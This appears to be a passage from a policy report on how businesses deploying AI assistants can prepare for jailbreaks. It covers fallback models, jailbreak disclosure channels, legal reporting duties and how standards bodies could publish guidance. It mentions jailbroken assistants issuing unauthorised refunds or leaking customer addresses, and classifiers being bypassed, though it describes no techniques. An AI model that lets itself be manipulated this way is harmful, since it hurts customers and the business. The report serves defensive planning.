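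A sudden withdrawal could happen again. An official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, he credited the company with "significant progress" and a commitment to work on standards for security assessments. If governments and providers agree on such standards, sudden withdrawals may become rarer, but deployers still can't assume they will get more notice than Anthropic did.

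Each possible replacement protects against a different kind of failure:

| Fallback | When it helps | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same provider | An order or a fault affects only the newest models | The provider fails, or suspends the deployer's account |
| A model from another provider in the same country | One provider is in trouble | The government restricts all models above some level of capability |
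| An open-weight model on the deployer's own computers | Someone else withdraws a hosted model | The deployer can't run it well, or has no filters for it |
| No model: order pages, a web form and staff | All of the above | Too many customers write at once |

In June the cheapest option would have worked, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. It would not have helped if the government had acted against the whole company. Politicians in Europe noticed this wider problem. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. If the retailer sells only in Europe, at least one of its fallbacks should not depend on a US company.

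An untested fallback model is of little use. The same instructions may make one model strict about refunds and another generous, and a tool that works with one may fail with the other. The retailer should put the fallback through its usual tests, repeat them when either model changes, and record which tools the fallback may use. If the tests are out of date when the main model becomes unavailable, the fallback can answer questions about hobs and ovens while staff handle refunds. Running the fallback for an hour early on a quiet morning will reveal most practical problems, such as an expired password or an account with no credit.

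Smaller changes are harder to notice. After Fable 5 returned, its new classifier sent more harmless coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 model. Anthropic said it would notify users each time, but a deployer can't tell how often this happens unless someone counts the notices. The retailer can run the same 50 harmless requests every morning and count the refusals. A rise from one refusal to five would justify calling the provider before customers complain.

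The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of people who use their AI, which is an unusual addition to a continuity plan. Such controls would be intrusive and almost useless for the retailer's public assistant, since nearly all its customers are foreign nationals from a US point of view. They make more sense for a US company with a few dozen employees on a restricted model. Some of those employees could have kept working if the provider had been able to rely on the company's checks.

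### Where to report a jailbreak

Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports of some jailbreaks, on conditions that vary by subject. The most open channel came out of the Fable 5 dispute. Anybody can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of that model to Anthropic without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that people who submit one may tell other affected providers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

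Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

Some secrecy is justified, because a jailbreak that becomes public before the provider fixes it can help criminals. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that confidentiality agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. In conventional security, researchers usually kept quiet for a few months and then published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to cover only the harmful output and the full prompts, and to allow reports to governments and to other providers whose models have the same weakness.

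A deployer has more to lose from such an agreement than an independent researcher does, because it has customers, and often a second supplier, to inform. Before an employee signs one, the retailer's lawyer should check that the company can still warn customers, answer a regulator, inform its insurer and notify its fallback model's provider. If the terms don't allow this, the retailer can report through its contract contact instead.

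Other providers offer much less. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which have no field for describing a technique. SpaceXAI gives an email address, but when Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is one cause of such silence, since a record that a company knew about a danger may later help someone prove negligence. A deployer's lawyers may also be tempted to stay silent, but a retailer that ignores a report about leaking addresses will probably fare worse in court than one that can show it acted within ten minutes.

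In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that passes reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. This means a reporter doesn't have to find the right contact at each company. The project is at an early stage and works only if providers respond. The retailer could use it for a jailbreak that probably affects other companies too, particularly if its own provider doesn't answer, but reporting a trick that works only on its refund rules would waste the coordinators' time.

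### What the law requires deployers to report

Reporting duties under EU law depend on the resulting harm rather than the technique, so a deployer has no general duty to report the jailbreak itself. The obscene limerick and the €85 refund need no report to a regulator, but the retailer may want to tell the police about organised fraud, and its insurance policy may require prompt notice of a loss.

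A leaked address is different because it is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The retailer must normally inform the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Weekends count, so if an employee learns of a leak at 20:00 on Friday, the deadline is 20:00 on Monday. The retailer can send the authority an incomplete report and add details later. If the risk to the customer is high, as it is for a woman hiding from a violent former partner, the retailer must also tell her without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and exempting breaches that don't pose a high risk, so the incident plan should link to the current rule instead of copying it.

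From December 2027, the AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to report any serious incident they identify. They must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an applicant's jailbreak led the retailer's recruitment system to reject people unlawfully, the retailer might have to report it even if it had lost no money.

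## How a national standards body could issue the guidance

Deployers could follow this advice more easily if one organisation published it as a single document and kept it up to date. A national standards body is an obvious candidate, because companies, courts and lawmakers already rely on its documents. But it usually works slowly and employs few people who study jailbreaks, so it would need help from agencies that study them.

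### Which bodies could issue it

| Type of body | Mandate | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body, such as BSI in the UK | Represents the country in international standards work and publishes standards that interested groups have agreed | One to three years for most documents | Voluntary, but contracts and laws often cite its standards |
| Government standards agency, such as NIST | Writes technical guidance and consults the public on it | Months for a draft, sometimes years for a final version | Voluntary for companies |
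| Cyber agency, such as the UK's NCSC | Warns organisations about attacks and advises on defence | Weeks to months | Advice, which people respect because the agency sees real attacks |
| AI security institute, such as UK AISI | Tests advanced models and their safeguards | Days to months for a test result | None over deployers, but its findings carry weight with providers |

ANSI, the US national standards body, accredits the organisations that write standards but doesn't write them itself. US guidance would therefore more likely come from NIST or an industry group.

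Some bodies fit more than one row. The US counterpart of UK AISI is part of NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate, which is to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. Like the rest of NIST, it also consults the public. In November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it sought comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

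Agencies sometimes publish jointly, which adds authority but doesn't guarantee that the result covers jailbreaks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". The document covers only incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This excludes jailbreaks, because a jailbroken agent is following an attacker's instructions. The practices on preserving evidence and shutting an agent down would still be useful to a deployer.

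### Four routes to publication

An agency writing guidance usually starts with a concept paper or a workshop. It then publishes a draft, takes comments, revises the text, and may consult again before the final version. For example, NIST is writing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and allowed 45 days for comments. According to the National Law Review, an initial public draft would follow. Anyone can comment, but the agency decides on the text, so no company can block it.

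BSI also offers a faster route, called a publicly available specification (PAS). A sponsor, often a government department or a trade association, pays for the work. BSI appoints an author and a steering group, consults the public and usually publishes within about a year. After about two years, it reviews the document, then renews it, withdraws it or develops it into a full standard. A PAS needs agreement from fewer people than a full standard does, which makes it quicker but gives it less weight.

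A full consensus standard starts with a proposal. A committee from industry, government, research and consumer groups drafts the text, publishes it for comment, works through the comments and votes. Consensus means that no important group still has a serious objection, so one determined group can delay the standard. An international standard typically takes about three years. The standards for providers under the EU's AI Act went through this kind of process and missed two deadlines.

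In national adoption, a standards body publishes an existing international or European standard under a national number, sometimes with a foreword on local law. Australia got its edition of ISO/IEC 42005 this way. Adoption is quick and keeps countries consistent, but it needs an existing standard, and there doesn't yet seem to be an international one mainly about jailbreaks. The nearest work in progress may be at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Its *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) is a draft on incidents in generative AI services that China's industry ministry helped submit in August.

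| Route | Who settles the text | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The agency | NIST's control overlays | 17 to 28 months, if NIST finishes in 2027 as planned |
| Fast-track specification | A steering group or single committee | ETSI's specification of April 2025 | 12 weeks after the UK Code |
| Consensus standard | National standards bodies, by vote | ETSI's standard of December 2025 | Seven and a half months after the specification |
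| National adoption | Nobody, since the text stays the same | Estonia's edition of the ETSI standard | 23 days after ETSI adopted it |

The last three times are unusually short because each step began with a text that somebody else had nearly finished.

### From the UK Code to a European standard

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The NCSC publishes guidelines on secure AI development, with the endorsement of 19 international partners |
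| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | The UK government consults on its plan for a code |
| 31 January 2025 | The government publishes the Code and an implementation guide |
| 23 April 2025 | ETSI publishes a technical specification with the same 13 principles |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards organisations comment and vote on a European standard |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts the standard |
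| 31 December 2025 and 6 January 2026 | Estonia's edition takes effect, and Slovenia publishes its own |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it |

The process took under 19 months from the start of the consultation to the European standard. It was this fast partly because the UK government planned the later steps in advance. The government said in the Code that it would submit the text to ETSI, then update the Code to match whatever ETSI produced. ETSI (2025) had its specification ready within three months, drawing on a committee of international organisations, government bodies and security experts.

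The text changed little but gained authority. It began as one government's voluntary document and became a standard that national standards organisations approved by vote, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports. A supplement on jailbreaks could follow the same path, starting as a national document and becoming a European one after deployers have used it for a year.

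The September 2026 deadline limits what such a supplement can contain. A European standards body can't keep a national standard that conflicts with ETSI's, so it couldn't, for example, drop the requirement to log users' actions. It could require somebody to read the logs, since ETSI already recommends that.

### NIST's overlays and the change of name

NIST started later than the UK and has further to go.

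| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Concept paper for a series of overlays |
| Late 2025 | NIST's first target for a public draft |
| 8 January 2026 | Annotated outline for predictive AI, with comments until 13 February |
| April to June 2026 | Second target, for drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume |
| 20 October 2026 | NIST renames the project |
| 2027 | Planned completion of all volumes, "pending available resources" |

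When NIST (2025) announced the concept paper, it proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, agents and developers. The volume on assistants such as the kitchen retailer's is planned as the third, after the overview and predictive AI. The project page, which NIST updated in October 2026, lists no public draft of any of the three, so the January outline was still the most advanced text 14 months after the announcement.

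The comparison with the UK is a little unfair, because the UK Code states each principle in a sentence or two, while NIST has to work out how dozens of specific controls apply to each kind of system. A deployer with a security team may find the overlays more useful once they are published, but a country that wants guidance for assistants soon can't rely on them.

The new name, "Super Intelligence", comes from the executive order that Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST left its older documents unchanged. In most other writing, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, but in US government guidance the term now includes chatbots that recommend products.

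In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now, though the change makes terminology harder for companies' governance programmes.

Other countries' guidance should keep the word "AI" and mention the American term in a note, so that readers can find the US documents. Contracts that cite NIST need to give the exact publication number and year. For example, the January outline matches its controls to attacks in the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, but the new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), has a different publication number, so someone will have to check whether the old references still work.

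NIST may also address deployers through its work on incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future tasks, including updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### China's standards committee

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, combines functions that most countries separate. It writes standards, but it prepared its main AI document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, after editions in 2024 and 2025. It has separate guidelines for building and deploying AI applications, for running them and for using them, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The committee publishes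 it in Chinese and English together, which makes it easier for other countries to borrow from.

A second TC260 document comes closer to an incident plan for jailbreaks. The committee consulted on it from 18 to 31 December 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* describes a draft with four severity levels. The final guide covers preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must report more serious incidents immediately and can report the rest routinely. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and "content security breaches". The latter would presumably include obscene output, which a Western security team might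 not count as an incident.

The consultation took only two weeks, but the committee didn't adopt the guide until 15 September 2025, almost nine months later. A short comment period doesn't guarantee that the rest of the process will be fast.

Like the UK, TC260 has used a document it could issue quickly as the basis for one that takes longer to produce. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, CSET's English translation of a draft Chinese standard, notes that the drafters started from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024.

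### How fast attacks change

Anthropic's newest classifiers looked strong in January 2026, but by May an automated attack was getting past the deployed version. NIST's overlay was still an outline at that point. Two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon reported a way it had found past the model's safeguards.

None of the four routes can keep up with that. A list of attacks written in May 2024, when the UK consultation opened, would have been 19 months old when ETSI adopted its standard. Even the NIST taxonomy, which exists to describe attacks, has come out only in 2023 and 2025, and the next edition is in draft.

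Only the parts of the guidance that mention particular models, techniques, test results or contact addresses go out of date quickly. The rest, which is most of what a deployer needs, lasts much longer. For example, the advice to give an assistant its own limited account was as good in December 2025 as in May 2024, and it will probably still be good in 2030.

### A stable core and an annex that changes

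A standards body can put the lasting advice in a core document and the rest in an annex that its maintainers revise every four months.

| Subject | In the core | In the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The twelve fields of the template | Recent events that should make owners reopen an assessment |
| Filters | Measure false positives on the system's own traffic | Current results for widely used classifiers |
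| Testing | Test each harm scenario before launch and after every change | Which kinds of attack to include, and which public tests have become too easy |
| Training | What each role has to be able to do | New signs of a jailbreak that staff should recognise |
| Incidents | The eight steps and who owns them | Providers' reporting channels and current legal deadlines |

The core can refer to "the current annex" without giving a date, so it never needs a vote when the annex changes. ETSI's documents already use this convention, in which a dated reference points only to that edition and an undated one points to the latest. ETSI has divided its own material in a similar way, with a separate implementation guide and a separate specification on how to assess conformity.

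In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, building on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. A deployer can reach the same conclusion more simply from how quickly attacks change.

The annex should contain only examples, recommended values and facts, not new requirements. If it could create requirements, its editors could change what thousands of companies must do under their contracts without consulting them. Deployers would also need time, perhaps three months, before an auditor could hold a new value against them.

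People who see attacks every week should maintain the annex. An AI security institute could draft it, because it knows which attacks work, and the cyber agency could add what it learns from real incidents. The standards body would own the core, publish both parts together and run a small panel to check each edition. That panel should include someone from a small deployer, who will notice when a recommended test takes too long for a small organisation, such as three days. Providers could correct errors about their own products but shouldn't have the final say.

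This division also protects the guidance if governments reorganise. The US institute has had three names since early 2024. A standards body is more likely to exist in the same form in five years, and it could appoint another editor if the institute closed.

A four-month cycle leaves little time for consultation. NIST allowed 39 days for comments on its latest taxonomy, and a comment period that long would take up about a third of the cycle. The editors could instead publish each edition immediately and use the comments to improve the next. The cyber agency can send same-day alerts about anything urgent. Each edition should carry an expiry date six months after publication, because a deployer that relies on an abandoned annex may be worse off than one that knows it has none.

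Like staff training, the annex should describe attacks only by their effects. Providers and vetted testers can exchange the details privately.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

Organisations don't have to follow a voluntary standard until someone with money or authority requires it, and large buyers are often the first to do so. Since 2014 the UK government has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for many of its contracts. It could likewise require suppliers to meet the guidance when public bodies buy chatbots. Private companies can include the same requirement in their own contracts. Instead of sending the seller of a finished chatbot a long list of questions, the kitchen retailer could add one line to the contract requiring the seller to meet the guidance and provide the evidence.

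Certification means that a third party has checked such promises. It works only if the requirements are specific enough to check, and a word like "regularly" is too vague for an auditor. For jailbreak risk, an auditor could reasonably certify that a deployer tested each harm scenario 300 times on a stated version and that the assistant's account can't open other people's orders. The auditor couldn't certify that the system resists jailbreaks, because the next attack may be better than the ones tested.

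Insurers can ask about the same measures on their application forms, and a customer that answers falsely may lose its cover. Small UK organisations that certify their whole business under Cyber Essentials can already get cyber insurance with the certificate. For jailbreaks, insurers probably have too few claims to know how much each measure reduces losses. They could start by asking whether the system can reach personal data it doesn't need, because that answer is the easiest to check.

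Courts consider published guidance when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, but neither guidance nor common practice binds them. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. A court could apply the same reasoning to a retailer whose AI assistant leaked addresses, if the retailer argued that other shops were equally careless. Guidance can also help a defendant. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's catalogue of controls.

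Regulators can give guidance force without a new law. The OCC's framework for bank examiners, for example, covers many uses of AI, including customer service. A bank that knows what its examiner will look for has a strong reason to follow the framework, whatever its formal status.

The strongest way to link guidance to legal duties is to cite it in law. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a standard the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. ETSI's security standard doesn't have that status, and the entry for Estonia's edition lists "None" under directives and regulations. If a law names one edition of the guidance, it will go out of date, but if it names the latest edition, a standards committee can change what the law requires. Lawmakers can avoid most of this difficulty by citing a dated edition of the core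 and leaving the annex out of the law.

### Objections

Critics of standards often say that companies fill in the forms and change nothing. The retailer could complete all twelve fields of the risk template and still have an assistant that can open every customer's record. Requirements that can be tested help with this. A tester can check in a minute that "the assistant's account cannot open another customer's order", whereas a company can answer "the organisation manages access" with a paragraph of prose. Some box-ticking will remain however the requirements are worded, and certificates may make it worse by giving companies a reason to do only what the auditor checks. But to meet a specific requirement, such as a refund cap in the payment system, a company must at least put the cap in place.

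The burden on small firms is a more serious worry. ETSI's specification expands its 13 principles into 72 items, and a shop with five employees won't work through them. The baseline for jailbreaks has eight measures. For example, a small firm with a finished public chatbot might spend four hours a year on the risk template, 12 hours on three rounds of test attempts, 15 minutes a week reading conversations and two hours on one exercise. That comes to 31 hours a year, or €930 at €30 an hour. An outside audit would probably cost more than that, so the guidance should state plainly that firms in the lower tiers don't need one. Otherwise large customers will demand the full version from even their smallest suppliers.

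Unlike large vendors, few shopkeepers can afford to send people to meetings for years. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations, including large and small companies, universities and governments, but they don't all have equal time to draft. Deployers should watch the wording on changes to the model. ETSI's standard says that developers "should" help deployers evaluate these changes, for example by giving them early access to new versions. "Shall" would be much better for the retailer, but a provider has an obvious commercial reason to prefer "should". Excluding vendors would be a mistake, because they know the most about how their safeguards fail. A standards body can instead limit their share of the seats, publish every comment with the committee's reply, and pay small deployers' expenses. Government sponsorship of a PAS would also remove the suspicion that a vendor had paid for the result.

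Many standards cost money, and a shop that has to pay over 200 Australian dollars to find out what it should do may not bother. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their committees' work, which is a fair argument for a standard on bolts but a weaker one for security advice that protects the public. Free access is also feasible, because ETSI lets anyone download its standards. Estonia's standards body sends readers to ETSI instead of selling its own copy, while an online shop sells Slovenia's edition of the same ETSI text. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest required access to certain standards that form part of EU law. An annex on jailbreaks would have no purpose if few people could read it, so a sponsor should pay to make the core free.

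Finally, each country might write its own version, so a retailer that sells in ten countries would have to compare ten documents. Cross-references reduce this work. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those from NIST and ISO, so a company can see where a measure it already has might count under another framework. However, a link shows only that two documents cover the same subject, and one may still require more than the other.

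Some of the divergence is deliberate. CAISI's mandate includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. China is competing for the same influence. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports an official count of 29 general standards and 49 for particular industries. A smaller country can't decide which of them prevails, but it can avoid adding to the confusion by starting from the ETSI text, using its definitions and writing only the few pages on jailbreaks that the text lacks.
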